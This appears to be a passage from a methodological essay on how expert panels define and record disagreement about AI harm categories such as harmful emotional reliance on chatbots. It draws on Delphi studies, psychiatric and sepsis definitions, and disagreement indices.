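Some cases will divide the panel because facts are missing. Mamaev and colleagues let their models label a text as having too little information to apply a definition. The models used this label for 8.6% to 63.2% of news reports about protests, depending on the model and definition. One definition, for example, required at least 50 participants, and many reports don't give a number. If the chatbot category required distress lasting six months, experts might apply it easily to complete case histories, but people classifying short news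 reports often couldn't.

Ambiguity and disagreement need different remedies. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested a procedure that measures why people are uncertain about each item, then either adds context or has them deliberate. For the most uncertain tenth of online comments rated for toxicity, this reduced ambiguity by 25.7% and disagreement by 11.2%. In a simulation, using the same remedy for every item reduced one kind of uncertainty but increased the other. A panel therefore shouldn't rely on discussion alone, or on rewriting the definition alone, to resolve divided cases.

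After revising the definition, the steering group needs to test it on new cases, because the old ones show only whether the group has solved the problems it already knew about. It also needs new people to classify them, because the panellists remember what they meant by the definition. It could randomly assign each person the old definition, the new one, or a paraphrase of the old one. The paraphrase would serve as a comparison, because rewording a definition can affect the answers even when the rule stays the same. In the study by Mamaev and colleagues, paraphrases changed between 1.4% and 22.2% of the models' labels on average, depending on the model and concept.

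The steering group should compare the newcomers' answers both with one another and with the panel's decisions. If 14 of 15 newcomers exclude the user in statement B after the panel voted to include him, they agree almost perfectly with one another, but the definition has not made the panel's decision clear to them.

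## When has expert consensus on a definition failed?

A trial with newcomers can show that people can't apply a definition, but consensus can fail in other ways. Experts may finish a study without agreeing, agree on a definition that evidence contradicts, or mistake their own values for facts. Many of the best-known failures come from medicine, where researchers can often check a definition against what later happened to patients. Researchers studying AI harms usually have much less to check a definition against.

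### A panel that never agreed

Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, wanted experts to identify the most pressing ethical problems of AI and the best ways to address them. They listed 1,200 experts, invited 231 and ran three rounds between October 2019 and October 2020. In the first round, 41 people answered open questions about the issues and possible remedies. In the second, 26 people rated the issues and 52 possible measures, such as laws, technical tools and education campaigns. In the third, 43 people each chose up to three of the 15 highest-scoring measures for immediate action.

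The most popular measure, systematic testing of AI systems, received 16 of the 117 choices, so at most 37% of the final panel picked it. The experts named much the same problems, including lack of transparency, loss of privacy and bias. But even those who chose the same measure disagreed about who should carry it out and how to tell whether it had worked.

Stahl and colleagues offer two explanations. "AI" covers such different technologies that no single list of problems and remedies fits them all, and the problems depend on one another, so a rule about personal data can affect discrimination as well as privacy. The first explanation is plausible because the survey asked about an even broader category, "smart information systems", which combine AI with big data analysis. The survey also described two of the issues, loss of autonomy and loss of human decision-making, in almost the same words.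 Experts in the 2026 risk study also interpreted "AI welfare" in different ways.

The design may also have hidden some agreement, because each expert could choose only three of the 15 measures. Even a panel that unanimously supported all 15 could have produced the same scattered votes. The shortlist could also exclude highly desirable measures, because it ranked them by the average of their ratings for desirability, feasibility and probability. A law rated 5 for desirability, 3 for feasibility and 2 for probability would average 3.3 and rank below a campaign rated 3.5 on all three. This may help explain why no legislative measure reached the final 15, which surprised Stahl and colleagues.

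The best safeguard would have been to settle what the experts were judging before asking them to judge it. For instance, a panel on "harmful emotional reliance on a chatbot" should know whether "chatbot" means only companion apps or also general assistants that people confide in. The team piloted every round on colleagues and selected experts, but this did not solve the problem. Further rounds would not have helped either, because the experts had different technologies in mind. The study also lacked a numerical consensus rule, but one would only have shown how far the panel was from agreement.

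The team also couldn't tell whether the disagreement was stable. Its ethics approval required fully anonymous answers, so it couldn't track individuals between rounds. At least 17 of the 43 people in the last round had not given usable answers in the previous round.

This is the mildest kind of failure, since nobody went on to use a definition that the panel had not really agreed on. The experts were also setting priorities for a whole field, which is much harder than deciding whether one category covers statement B, about the user in lasting distress after the company changes the chatbot.

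### Criteria that clinicians applied differently

The American Psychiatric Association (APA) publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, which lists criteria for each diagnosis. Before publishing the fifth edition, the APA ran field trials at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, and neither knew of any earlier diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier et al., 2013) reports kappas, which measure agreement beyond chance, for the 23 diagnoses with enough patients. It rates five as very good (0.60 to 0.79), nine as good (0.40 to 0.59), six as questionable (0.20 to 0.39) and three as unacceptable.

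Major depression and generalised anxiety disorder, two of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, were among the questionable ones, with kappas of 0.28 and 0.20 in adults. Psychiatrists had agreed on the criteria for major depression long before, and the new edition had not changed them.

If one clinician has given a patient a diagnosis, the chance that a second clinician gives the same one is roughly the share of all patients who receive it, plus kappa times the share who do not. The table applies this calculation to some published results.

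| Diagnosis and site | Share of patients diagnosed | Kappa | Chance that the second clinician makes the same diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder, Houston | 42% | 0.69 | 82% |
| Major depression, Los Angeles | 28% | 0.42 | 58% |
| Major depression, Houston | 36% | 0.25 | 52% |
| Major depression, San Antonio | 19% | 0.13 | 30% |
| Generalised anxiety disorder, Philadelphia | 20% | 0.20 | 36% |
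| Borderline personality disorder, Toronto | 4% | 0.75 | 76% |
| Borderline personality disorder, Houston | 8% | 0.34 | 39% |

Regier and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to patients having several disorders at once. One clinician may diagnose a veteran with post-traumatic stress, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while another puts all his symptoms down to post-traumatic stress. They then agree on only one of the four diagnoses. David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, also noted in Psychiatric News (2012) that symptoms of depression and anxiety can change over several weeks, so the second clinician may have seen a patient in a different state.

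Before the results came out, a letter to a psychiatric journal, *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, objected to plans to accept such low kappas. It pointed out that researchers studying the diagnosis of skin lesions in children had called their own kappas of 0.39 to 0.43 "poor". In the field trials, values from 0.40 counted as good.

The field trials were the right safeguard, and for some diagnoses they worked. According to Psychiatric News' *What We Learned From DSM-5 Field Trials*, the APA substantially revised or stopped proposing all three diagnoses with unacceptable reliability. But a trial can only reveal a problem, not fix it. A journal editorial, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, explains that the responsible group had decided to leave the criteria for depression alone and to create new diagnoses for mixtures of depression and anxiety. The new mixed diagnosis had a kappa of about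 0, so adding it only gave clinicians another boundary to disagree about.

Another vote on the criteria would not have exposed the problem, and neither would an easier trial. For the previous edition, researchers selected their patients carefully, used highly trained clinicians and often had two of them rate the same videotaped interview. Clinicians in ordinary practice have none of these advantages. Agreement on borderline personality disorder was also much higher in Toronto than in Houston, a gap that the seemingly acceptable combined kappa of 0.54 does not show. A steering group that tests a harm definition on only one team of labellers could happen to choose a team that agrees more than others would.

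Some of the causes would not affect AI harms. Two people who label the same chat log see the same evidence, so a change in the user can't explain their disagreement. But overlap between conditions is likely to be just as troublesome. If a user has dropped his friends, lost sleep and spent his savings on a chatbot, one labeller might record three harms and another only emotional reliance.

Psychiatrists once reduced this problem with a hierarchy, in which a diagnosis such as major depression overrode a "lower" one such as generalised anxiety. Regier and colleagues describe how later editions removed part of the hierarchy because it discarded valuable clinical information. The makers of a harm taxonomy have the same choice. Allowing only one label per incident would make the labels more consistent, but it would also leave the man's lost savings out of counts of financial harm.

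### A threshold that patient records contradicted

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can make the organs fail. In 1991, a consensus conference defined it as infection plus at least two of four signs of inflammation: an abnormal temperature, a fast heartbeat, fast breathing (or low carbon dioxide in the blood) and an abnormal white blood cell count. Sepsis with organ failure was called "severe sepsis". In 2001, a task force recognised some of the definitions' weaknesses but had too little evidence to propose an alternative, so the definitions stayed largely the same for more than two decades.

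*Systemic inflammatory response syndrome criteria in defining severe sepsis* (Kaukonen, Bailey and colleagues, 2015) tested the requirement that patients have at least two signs of systemic inflammation, using records from 172 intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand. Between 2000 and 2013, 109,663 patients had both an infection and organ failure, but 13,278 of them (12.1%) had fewer than two signs and so did not meet the official definition of severe sepsis. *Systemic inflammatory response syndrome in Sepsis-3*, a later and much smaller study, found a similar share, 93 of 631 patients.

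The excluded patients were less ill on average. In the last year of the Australian and New Zealand data, 9.3% of them died, compared with 18.3% of those who met the definition, so the signs were related to risk. But the risk of death rose steadily with each additional sign, with no jump at two, where the conference had set the cutoff. The cutoff excluded many patients who were in serious danger.

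The old definition also included too many people. Someone with flu, a temperature of 38.5°C and a pulse of 95 counted as having sepsis, because they had an infection and two of the signs. Mervyn Singer, who co-chaired the task force that replaced the definition, complained that anyone with a suspected infection and these signs became "septic" whether or not they were really sick.

A task force of 19 specialists published *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* in 2016. It separated the definition of sepsis from the clinical criteria for recognising it, which a 1991 conference had combined. Sepsis-3 defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a "dysregulated host response to infection". Doctors recognise it mainly by a rise of at least two points on SOFA, a score of organ function.

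The task force then checked candidate criteria against the records of 148,907 patients with suspected infections at 12 hospitals in Pennsylvania, and against data on more than 700,000 other patients. One measure was how well each score separated patients who died from those who survived, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In intensive care, SOFA reached 0.74 and the old signs 0.64. On other wards, SOFA reached 0.79 and the old signs 0.76, a small improvement.

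The records also helped with a question that votes alone could not settle. Only 11 of 17 members (65%) agreed that a high level of lactate in the blood reflects the failure of cells in sepsis, which would fail both a 75% threshold and Lawshe's test. But among patients who needed drugs to keep up their blood pressure, 42.3% of those with raised lactate died, compared with 30.1% of the others. The task force made raised lactate one of the criteria for septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. The death rates show that lactate helps identify the patients in most danger, though they don't prove that the 11 members were right about cells.

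The 1991 conference would have needed a comparison of this kind to find the fault. The experts were wrong about the illness itself, so a better vote wouldn't have revealed the error. A reliability trial might even have reassured them, since two nurses can easily agree on a temperature and a pulse.

Researchers also have to collect cases without first applying the definition they want to test. Kaukonen and colleagues could count the patients the old definition missed only because their records included everyone with an infection and organ failure. For septic shock, the 2016 task force first used a registry whose patients all had at least two of the old signs, so the registry excluded patients the old definition had missed. The task force repeated that analysis on two other sets of hospital records, which makes the result more convincing.

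AI incident databases have the registry's problem. A case usually gets in because somebody thought a chatbot had done harm, so a database can't show how many harmed people a definition overlooks. To find out, researchers would have to follow a broad group of chatbot users, including those who don't meet the definition, and record what happens to their work, health and friendships. If users just below a threshold of six hours a day fared as badly as those just above it, the threshold would look as arbitrary as the requirement for two signs of inflammation. Such a study would take years, and companies hold much of the necessary data.

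Even then, the comparison with sepsis would be incomplete. The sepsis task force could use death as its main test because everyone agrees that death from an infection is bad. A follow-up study could show whether people who drop their friends for a chatbot become lonely or ill, but not whether losing one's friends is a harm in itself.

### A diagnosis that rested on values

The first edition of the DSM (1952) listed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second (1968) as a "sexual deviation". *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) describes how American psychiatrists formed this view from a skewed sample of people who had sought treatment and, for some theories, prisoners.

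Researchers outside psychiatry studied people who were not psychiatric patients. Alfred Kinsey and his collaborators surveyed thousands of them and found that homosexuality was more common than psychiatrists believed. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared the psychological test results of 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men and found no more signs of disturbance among the gay men. According to Drescher, psychiatrists mostly ignored this work, and the diagnosis stayed in the 1968 edition.

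Evidence alone did not persuade the American Psychiatric Association (APA) to stop classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder. Gay activists disrupted its annual meetings in 1970 and 1971, and the APA began inviting them to speak. In 1972, the psychiatrist John Fryer, disguised because he feared for his career, described the discrimination that gay psychiatrists faced. A subcommittee under Robert Spitzer also examined what mental disorders have in common. Spitzer concluded that almost all of them regularly caused distress or impaired social functioning, and that homosexuality did not. EBSCO's *Homosexuality Is Delisted by the APA* records that the APA's trustees voted to remove the diagnosis on 15 December 1973, by 13 votes to none with two abstentions.

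About 200 psychiatrists petitioned for a referendum on the trustees' decision. *Psychiatrists Approve Change on Homosexuals* (Schmeck, 1974), in the *New York Times*, reported that 5,854 members supported the trustees, 3,810 opposed them and 367 abstained. Support was 58% counting abstentions, which is the figure usually given, and 61% without them. *8 Psychiatrists Are Seeking New Vote on Homosexuality as Mental Illness* (Kihss, 1974) put the number of eligible voters at 17,910, so 33% of them voted for the change and 21% against it.

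These numbers would not have met the consensus rules of most Delphi studies. With a 75% threshold, the profession would have had no consensus either way on whether homosexuality was a disorder, so the result would have depended on the default. If removing a diagnosis had required 75% support, the diagnosis would have stayed in the manual against the wishes of most voters. A steering group that requires strong agreement for every change similarly protects whatever is in the first draft.

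The referendum also damaged the profession's reputation. Psychiatric News' *Courageous Actions Led to Removal of Homosexuality as a Diagnosis in DSM* notes that psychiatry's opponents argued for decades that a majority vote had decided what counts as an illness. Drescher replies that members voted on whether to support the trustees' decision and the scientific process behind it, and that the people who wanted to keep the diagnosis had asked for the vote. The second point is stronger, because members knew how the result would affect the manual, whatever the exact question was.

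The change was also incomplete. The trustees replaced the old diagnosis with "sexual orientation disturbance", which applied to people who were distressed by their same-sex attraction or wanted to change it. The third edition replaced that with a similar diagnosis, which the APA removed only in 1987. Critics had asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height also had a mental disorder.

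Any definition that relies on distress raises the question of where the distress comes from. A gay man in 1974 might have been distressed because his employer would fire him for being gay. Similarly, a man who enjoys talking to a chatbot might be miserable because his relatives mock him for it. A definition that counts all distress would include him, and would wrongly attribute the distress his relatives cause to his use of the chatbot. The panel should therefore decide where distress has to come from to count towards "harmful emotional reliance".

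Several of the usual safeguards would have missed the fault in 1952. Two separate panels of psychoanalysts would probably both have approved the diagnosis, and so passed Dalkey's test that similar groups should reach similar results. A high content validity ratio would only have measured how widely the panelists shared the belief. Psychiatrists might also have classified patients consistently, since they could ask patients whom they were attracted to.

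Two other safeguards, studying people who had never sought treatment and giving gay people a say in the definition, would have had a better chance of working. Spitzer also helped by checking each category against a general definition of disorder, which forced psychiatrists to state what they thought was wrong with being gay. Anonymity might have helped a little. In a Delphi study, gay psychiatrists such as Fryer could have given their reasons without risking their jobs, although their colleagues could still have outvoted them.

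A panel on chatbot harms could easily repeat the mistake of generalising from patients, and its clinicians may find it obvious that a healthy person prefers human company. The comparison is limited, because a chatbot is a commercial product whose maker may profit from keeping people attached to it. There may be good reasons to include a contented user in the category that don't depend on disapproving of how he lives, but the panel should have to state them.

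### Sackman's case against Delphi

Harold Sackman thought the Delphi method itself was at fault. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a report for the RAND Corporation, where the method began, drew on about 150 Delphi studies. He called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and urged companies and governments to stop using it until experiments showed that it worked.

He argued that organisers can produce agreement about almost anything. He cited a 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who put people in a dark room with a fixed point of light that appeared to move. When people hear one another's estimates of how far the light has moved, their answers converge within a few rounds, at about the same pace as in a Delphi study, even though the light never moved.

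Sackman's second example was a 1938 study in which people predicted how many members the Communist Party of the United States would have the next year. Of those shown the correct figures for earlier years, 83% answered between 30,000 and 40,000. Of those shown figures five times too high, 76% answered between 150,000 and 200,000. The members of each group largely agreed with one another because of the figures the researcher had given them. In the much later study of psychiatric care by Barrios and colleagues, strong support for a topic tended to grow after feedback, which is at least compatible with Sackman's suspicion.

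He also thought that Delphi questions were too vague and that experts answered them too quickly. A one-sentence description of a future event leaves so much open that each expert imagines a different event. As a panellist in one study, he timed himself and answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each. He told the organiser that he had no confidence in his answers.

Delphi's defenders reacted angrily. Olaf Helmer, who had developed the method with Dalkey, replied that Sackman's attack rested almost entirely on misconceptions, and in 1975 a forecasting journal devoted an issue to responses. Sackman had left himself open to criticism by not systematically comparing Delphi with competing techniques, and he admitted that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable.

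Later experiments gave Delphi's defenders better evidence. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed studies that compared Delphi groups with other groups. In 12 studies, Delphi did better than simply combining the answers of people who had no contact with one another, and in two it did worse. It did better than ordinary group discussion in five studies and worse in one. It did not consistently beat other structured procedures. So Sackman was probably wrong to dismiss the method for forecasting, though his request for comparative experiments was reasonable.

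This evidence is much less useful for definitions, which have no right answer to check against. Khodyakov (2023) describes the aim of Delphi more modestly, as exploring whether a diverse group of experts has a consensus. On that view, a study that ends in disagreement has still achieved its aim. Khodyakov also notes that people often use expert consensus in place of empirical evidence where none exists. Most panels on AI harms are in that situation.

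Sackman's complaints about vague questions and hasty answers therefore remain the most relevant ones. Using boundary cases removes much of the vagueness, since "a man who has stopped answering his daughter's calls" is more specific than "emotional dependence". To slow the experts down, the steering group can ask for fewer votes and require a reason for each, and it can record how long each answer took. If half of the panel spent less than 20 seconds on a page-long case, their agreement deserves little weight.

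### What explicit criteria made possible

Flawed criteria can still be much more useful than none. Psychiatrists adopted explicit criteria in 1980, in the third edition of the DSM, mainly so that different clinicians would give the same patient the same diagnosis. Regier and colleagues credit this change with clearly better communication between clinicians and more productive research. A researcher who studies depression can tell colleagues elsewhere which patients she included, even if other clinicians would have diagnosed some of them differently.

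Explicit criteria also make it easier to discover mistakes. The 1991 definition of sepsis stated exactly which signs a patient needed, so Kaukonen and colleagues could show that it missed one patient in eight. If the conference had only described sepsis as "a severe reaction to infection", doctors could have interpreted the words to fit every patient, and no study could have proved the definition wrong. The one-line draft definition of "harmful emotional reliance" is just as hard to prove wrong. Adding a requirement such as six months of distress might be a mistake, but researchers could test whether it was.

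Revision can therefore be a sign that a process works. The 2016 sepsis task force expected others to revise its criteria, and said that future versions should use an improved version of the organ score or a better scoring system. But revision can also make statistics harder to compare over time. The task force abolished the term "severe sepsis", so doctors who counted those cases under the old definition can't directly compare their figures with later ones. The keepers of an AI incident database would have the same problem if they changed a category, unless they relabelled the old incidents or kept both labels for a time.

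Revision can also come very late. The two-sign requirement for sepsis lasted 25 years, and the last diagnosis specific to homosexuality left the manual 35 years after the first one entered it. Companies change chatbots every few months, so a harm definition could be out of date long before anyone collects the kind of evidence that changed the definition of sepsis. Until then, taxonomy maintainers will have to rely on weaker signals, such as user complaints, incidents that fit no category and cases that labellers keep disagreeing on.

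It would help if the panel decided in advance what evidence should reopen a question. Suppose it excludes statement C because it expects contented heavy users to stay well. It could record that expectation beside the definition and agree to vote again if a follow-up study finds many of these users depressed or isolated two years later. If the panel instead excludes statement C because it believes adults may spend their time as they like, the same study would give it much less reason to change its mind.

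## How should disagreement be recorded?

An average can describe a view that nobody on the panel holds. Suppose 15 experts rate statement C, about very long daily chatbot use without distress or other loss, from 1 (clearly outside the category) to 9 (clearly inside it). Eight give it an 8 and seven give it a 2. The mean is 5.2, which looks like general uncertainty, although every expert has a firm opinion. The median of 8 is even more misleading, because anyone who saw only that number would think the panel had included C.

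Panels of doctors often use the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method to judge which patients should have a treatment, and it includes a check for this problem. Panellists rate each statement from 1 to 9, and a median of 7 or more normally counts as approval. But the organisers also calculate a disagreement index, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that the method permits:

disagreement index = (70th percentile − 30th percentile) / permitted range

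permitted range = 2.35 + 1.5 × (distance from 5 to the midpoint of the two percentiles)

For statement C, the 30th percentile is 2 and the 70th is 8, a range of 6. Their midpoint is 5, so the permitted range is 2.35 and the index is 6/2.35, or about 2.6. An index above 1 means the panel is divided. *An international RAND/UCLA expert panel to determine the optimal diagnosis and management*, a paper on burns to the airways, classed every divided statement as "uncertain", whatever its median.

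The method permits a wider range when the ratings lean towards one end of the scale. Its developers chose the two constants to match an older rule, under which a panel of nine was divided if at least three people rated a treatment from 1 to 3 and at least three rated it from 7 to 9. *Worked example of the RAND appropriateness method* applies the formula to 28 ratings with a median of 2, which on its own would count as a clear rejection. The percentiles are 2 and 6, which give a range of 4 and a permitted range of 3.85. The panel has no consensus because its range slightly exceeds the permitted one.

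The next table compares statement C with three other sets of ratings, using Microsoft Excel's method of calculating percentiles.

| Ratings from 15 experts | Mean | Median | 30th and 70th percentiles | Permitted range | Disagreement index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight 8s, seven 2s | 5.2 | 8 | 2 and 8 | 2.35 | 2.6 |
| Three 6s, twelve 5s | 5.2 | 5 | 5 and 5 | 2.35 | 0 |
| Ten 8s, five 2s | 6.0 | 8 | 3.2 and 8 | 3.25 | 1.5 |
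| Eleven 8s, four 2s | 6.4 | 8 | 8 and 8 | 6.85 | 0 |

The index distinguishes an evenly split panel from an undecided one with the same mean. But it ignores the lowest and highest 30% of the ratings, so four dissenters out of 15 have no effect on it, and it falls from 1.5 to 0 when a single expert changes a 2 to an 8. The index is useful for finding statements that split a panel nearly in half, but readers also need the number of experts who chose each point on the scale.

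The record also needs to show how many panellists chose none of the ratings. *Actionable solutions to address antibody validation failures*, a study of laboratory research, left "don't know" answers out of the index it used to measure disagreement, so the number of ratings behind the index varied from item to item. A panel that votes only "covered" or "not covered" doesn't need an index, since a count of eight to seven already shows the split.

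### Words, facts and values

A vote count doesn't show why the panel is split, and a majority vote treats every split the same way, even though the remedy depends on the reason. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why people who label AI outputs as safe or unsafe disagree. They may misunderstand the task, for example by judging the user's request instead of the AI's reply. They may also interpret a vague rule differently or have different values.

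These labellers all read the same text, but experts on a harm category can also disagree about facts that no text contains, such as what happens to heavy chatbot users in later years.

| Source of disagreement | Example for statement C | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | An expert overlooks the words "without distress" | Asking her to check her answer |
| Words | Experts disagree about whether lost sleep is an "other loss" | Clearer wording and a new vote |
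| Facts | Experts disagree about whether contented heavy users become ill later | A study that follows such users |
| Values | Experts disagree about whether contented reliance is a harm in itself | Discussion may change some minds, but someone may have to decide |

Saeri and colleagues make a similar distinction in interpreting their survey of AI risks. They consider disagreement about who is vulnerable to a risk largely factual, because better evidence could show who is exposed to it, but see disagreement about who is responsible as largely a matter of values. For example, more evidence won't settle whether suppliers of computing power and data are responsible for risks from interacting AI systems, because the answer depends on how much weight one gives to distant causes.

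The distinction is sound, but Saeri and colleagues' survey questions did not cleanly separate the two kinds of disagreement. The survey defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence. Whether a company has the skills to reduce a risk is partly a factual question, yet experts gave one rating for all three. The survey also grouped suppliers of computing power with suppliers of data, although experts commented that their responsibilities differ. Two experts who rated this group differently could have been disagreeing about values, facts or which companies they had in mind. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

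A steering group can separate disagreement about facts from disagreement about values by asking experts how they would vote if the facts were known. For statement C, it could ask each expert to imagine a good study finding that contented heavy users stay well for five years, and then one finding that most of them become depressed. Suppose three of the eight supporters would drop C after the first study, and two of the seven opponents would include it after the second. C would then get five votes after the first study and ten after the second, both short of the 12 that Lawshe's test requires. Ten of the 15 experts would vote the same way in either case.

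The study would still be worth doing, but it wouldn't settle whether C belongs in the category. The steering group would also learn from the answers that five experts were voting partly on what happens to users later. The group could then ask whether the category should include people who are merely at risk, which the draft definition leaves open.

Experts' explanations of their votes may be unreliable. Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. They instead infer each annotator's rules from the labels. They start with a list of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, that may be relevant to safety. For each annotator, they fit a simple model that treats a text as safe by default and learns which concepts lead the annotator to call it unsafe. When the annotators were language models, this approach predicted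 more than 80% of their labels correctly.

A panel of 15 experts wouldn't produce enough labels for such a model, but the steering group can do something similar by hand. It can change one detail of a case at a time and see when an expert's vote changes. Suppose a psychologist excludes the case of a contented man who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day, but includes it once the group adds that he has given up the piano and doesn't miss it. She evidently cares about what he has lost, even if her written reason mentions only distress.

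Oesterling and colleagues also warn that clarifying an ambiguous rule often requires a choice between values. Suppose the steering group explains that "other loss" includes friendships the user doesn't miss. That makes statement C easier to apply, but it also implies that people can suffer a loss without minding it, which is much of what the experts disagree about. The steering group should therefore put the change to a vote instead of treating it as an editorial correction.

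### Is "harm" an essentially contested concept?

Some disagreements about values may never end. Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that the proper use of certain concepts, including art and democracy, "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". He held that no argument can resolve these disputes, but that each side may have "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence".

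Gallie illustrated this with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. It has no points or judges, and the champion is the team that plays best. One team relies on speed, another on accuracy and another on spin. Each team's supporters call it the true champion and try to persuade everyone else. They know which team currently has the largest following, but they don't accept that this makes it the best.

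A concept is essentially contested in this sense only if people use it to credit someone with a "valued achievement". The achievement must have several parts that people can reasonably rank differently, and its form must be able to change unpredictably with circumstances. People who use the concept must also know that others use it differently and have some understanding of why.

"Harm" fails Gallie's condition about achievement if the condition is taken literally, because being harmed isn't an achievement. One could extend his idea by treating harm as damage to well-being, which people value. The other conditions then fit quite well. Well-being includes health, friendship, money and control over one's life, and people rank these differently. New technology also creates cases that earlier definitions could hardly have anticipated, such as grief for a discontinued chatbot. If a Delphi study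 circulates reasons as well as votes, the panellists also learn why others disagree.

Gallie also considered the objection that people in such disputes may be using one word for two concepts. He answered that they are arguing about the same thing if they all acknowledge a common model, as the imaginary teams do when they try to imitate the same great players of the past. Experts on chatbots may not share a common model of "harmful emotional reliance". A psychiatrist may be thinking of addiction, while a sociologist may be thinking of people who no longer need their neighbours.

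In that case, the steering group could split the category into "distressing reliance" and "reliance that displaces other relationships". The experts might agree on both, and statement C would fall into neither. The group should try this before concluding that the dispute is endless, because calling a concept essentially contested can become an excuse for not writing a clearer definition.

Even if the dispute never ends, the maintainers of a taxonomy can rule on C for their own purposes without claiming to have discovered what harm is. Gallie mentions a similar case, in which a philosopher proposes a meaning and people adopt it because they would rather do so than go on disagreeing.

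### Methods that look for disagreement

Most Delphi organisers hope for agreement, but the policy Delphi is designed to draw out the strongest opposing positions. Murray Turoff introduced it in 1969 for questions on which, in his view, there are informed advocates but no experts. He thought decision-makers needed the options and the arguments for each, and could then decide for themselves. Schifano and Niederberger count the policy Delphi among the variants whose approach researchers have clearly explained and justified.

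In a policy Delphi, the organisers recruit people from every side of an issue. The panellists list the options, take positions, give their reasons and rate one another's arguments. They rate an argument's importance separately from its validity, because a wrong argument can still matter if many people believe it. They can decline to judge, but they can't give a neutral answer. If the votes on an item are polarised, the organisers ask for more comments and circulate them before the panel votes again. A panel may move from agreement to disagreement because its members discover that the question is harder than they thought.

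For statement C, one panellist might argue that the user's contentment proves little, because the company profits from keeping him attached. If all 15 experts accept that the company profits, but only eight think this bears on whether he is harmed, the organisers know that the dispute is about relevance, and more evidence about the company's profits won't resolve it.

The organisers of a policy Delphi choose people for their opposing views, so the number on each side can't be used to estimate how common those views are among experts in general. A steering group could avoid this problem by keeping its original panel and using only the policy Delphi's procedure for collecting and rating arguments.

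Organisers can also look at how dissent is distributed across groups. Suppose the panel has six clinicians, five chatbot users and four engineers. One simple measure adds up the differences in average rating between every pair of groups. The next table shows this measure for two panels that both split eight to seven, again with ratings of 8 for inclusion and 2 for exclusion.

| | Clinicians for and against | Users for and against | Engineers for and against | Sum of differences between groups |
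|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups disagree with one another | 5 and 1 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 2 | 7.6 |
| Each group disagrees internally | 3 and 3 | 3 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 1.2 |

Both panels have a disagreement index of 2.6, but in one, clinicians and users are on opposite sides, while in the other, every group is split. In the first panel, the steering group should ask what clinicians and users each know or value that the other group doesn't. In the second, a person's profession explains little about their view, so the steering group should look for other reasons.

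A split between groups this small can only suggest a difference to investigate. Even if clinicians and users were equally likely to vote each way, a split at least as uneven as five to one in one group and one to four in the other would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Profession may also be the wrong way to divide a panel. In the study of burns to the airways, plastic surgeons said they knew little about managing the airway or mechanical ventilation, so for those topics the researchers analysed the ratings of the ten anaesthetists and intensive care specialists separately.

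Members of a minority should be able to write a short statement of their own, because numbers can't show what they believe. If the steering group summarises their position instead, it may choose the argument that is easiest to answer. However, a statement can reveal who wrote it. If only one user on the panel has lost a chatbot companion to an update, a sentence about that experience would identify her. The steering group should show contributors the text before publishing it and let them remove such details.

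In *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?*, an editorial about intensive care research, Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026) write that reporting disagreement as rigorously as consensus "should be considered a methodological standard, not an afterthought". They regard statements that never reach consensus as signs of real disagreement between experts, often on the questions that most need research. They also warn that panellists may drop out, feel pressure from majority feedback, or endorse whatever sounds professionally proper. On an AI harm panel, for example, a psychologist might hesitate to write, even anonymously, that there is nothing wrong with talking to a chatbot all day.

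Their proposal is good, but persistent disagreement doesn't always mean experts hold opposing views. The experts who rated "AI welfare and rights" in the 2026 risk study were answering different questions, so publishing their split as a difference of opinion would have been as misleading as publishing an average. The steering group has to investigate the cause of a disagreement before reporting it.

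### A dissent record for statement C

A dissent record gives the statement, the votes by round and group, the reasons on each side, the type of disagreement, an interim ruling, who made it and when it will be reviewed. The invented record below uses the panel whose clinicians and users disagree. Ratings from 7 to 9 count as votes to include the case, and ratings from 1 to 3 as votes to exclude it.

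| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | "The category covers very long daily use without distress or other loss." The wording stayed the same in both rounds of voting. |
| Votes by round | Round 2: nine for, six against. Round 3: eight for, seven against. One panellist changed sides and nobody left. |
| Votes by group, round 3 | Clinicians: five for, one against. Chatbot users: one for, four against. Engineers: two for, two against. |
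| Reasons for including the case | Someone who spends most of the day with a product built to hold his attention has lost some control over his life, even if he enjoys it. Three supporters also expect such users to become isolated or depressed. |
| Reasons for excluding the case | Adults may spend their time as they like, and nobody calls six hours of reading a harm. A category that includes contented people would make the figures for real suffering useless. |
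| Type of disagreement | Mainly values: ten panellists would vote the same way whatever a follow-up study found. Partly facts: the other five would consider its results. |
| Interim ruling | Not covered. Labellers mark these cases "contested: C" and leave them out of the official count. |
| Who made the ruling | The steering group, by four votes to one. The panel did not reach a verdict. |
| Date for review | 1 December 2027, or earlier if a study follows contented heavy users for at least a year. |

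The record shows that the panel's division was stable, since 14 of the 15 experts voted the same way twice. The expert who switched, a chatbot user, had first voted to include the case. The steering group should report this and, with her permission, explain what changed her mind. If anyone had left after round 2, their earlier votes would also belong in the record.

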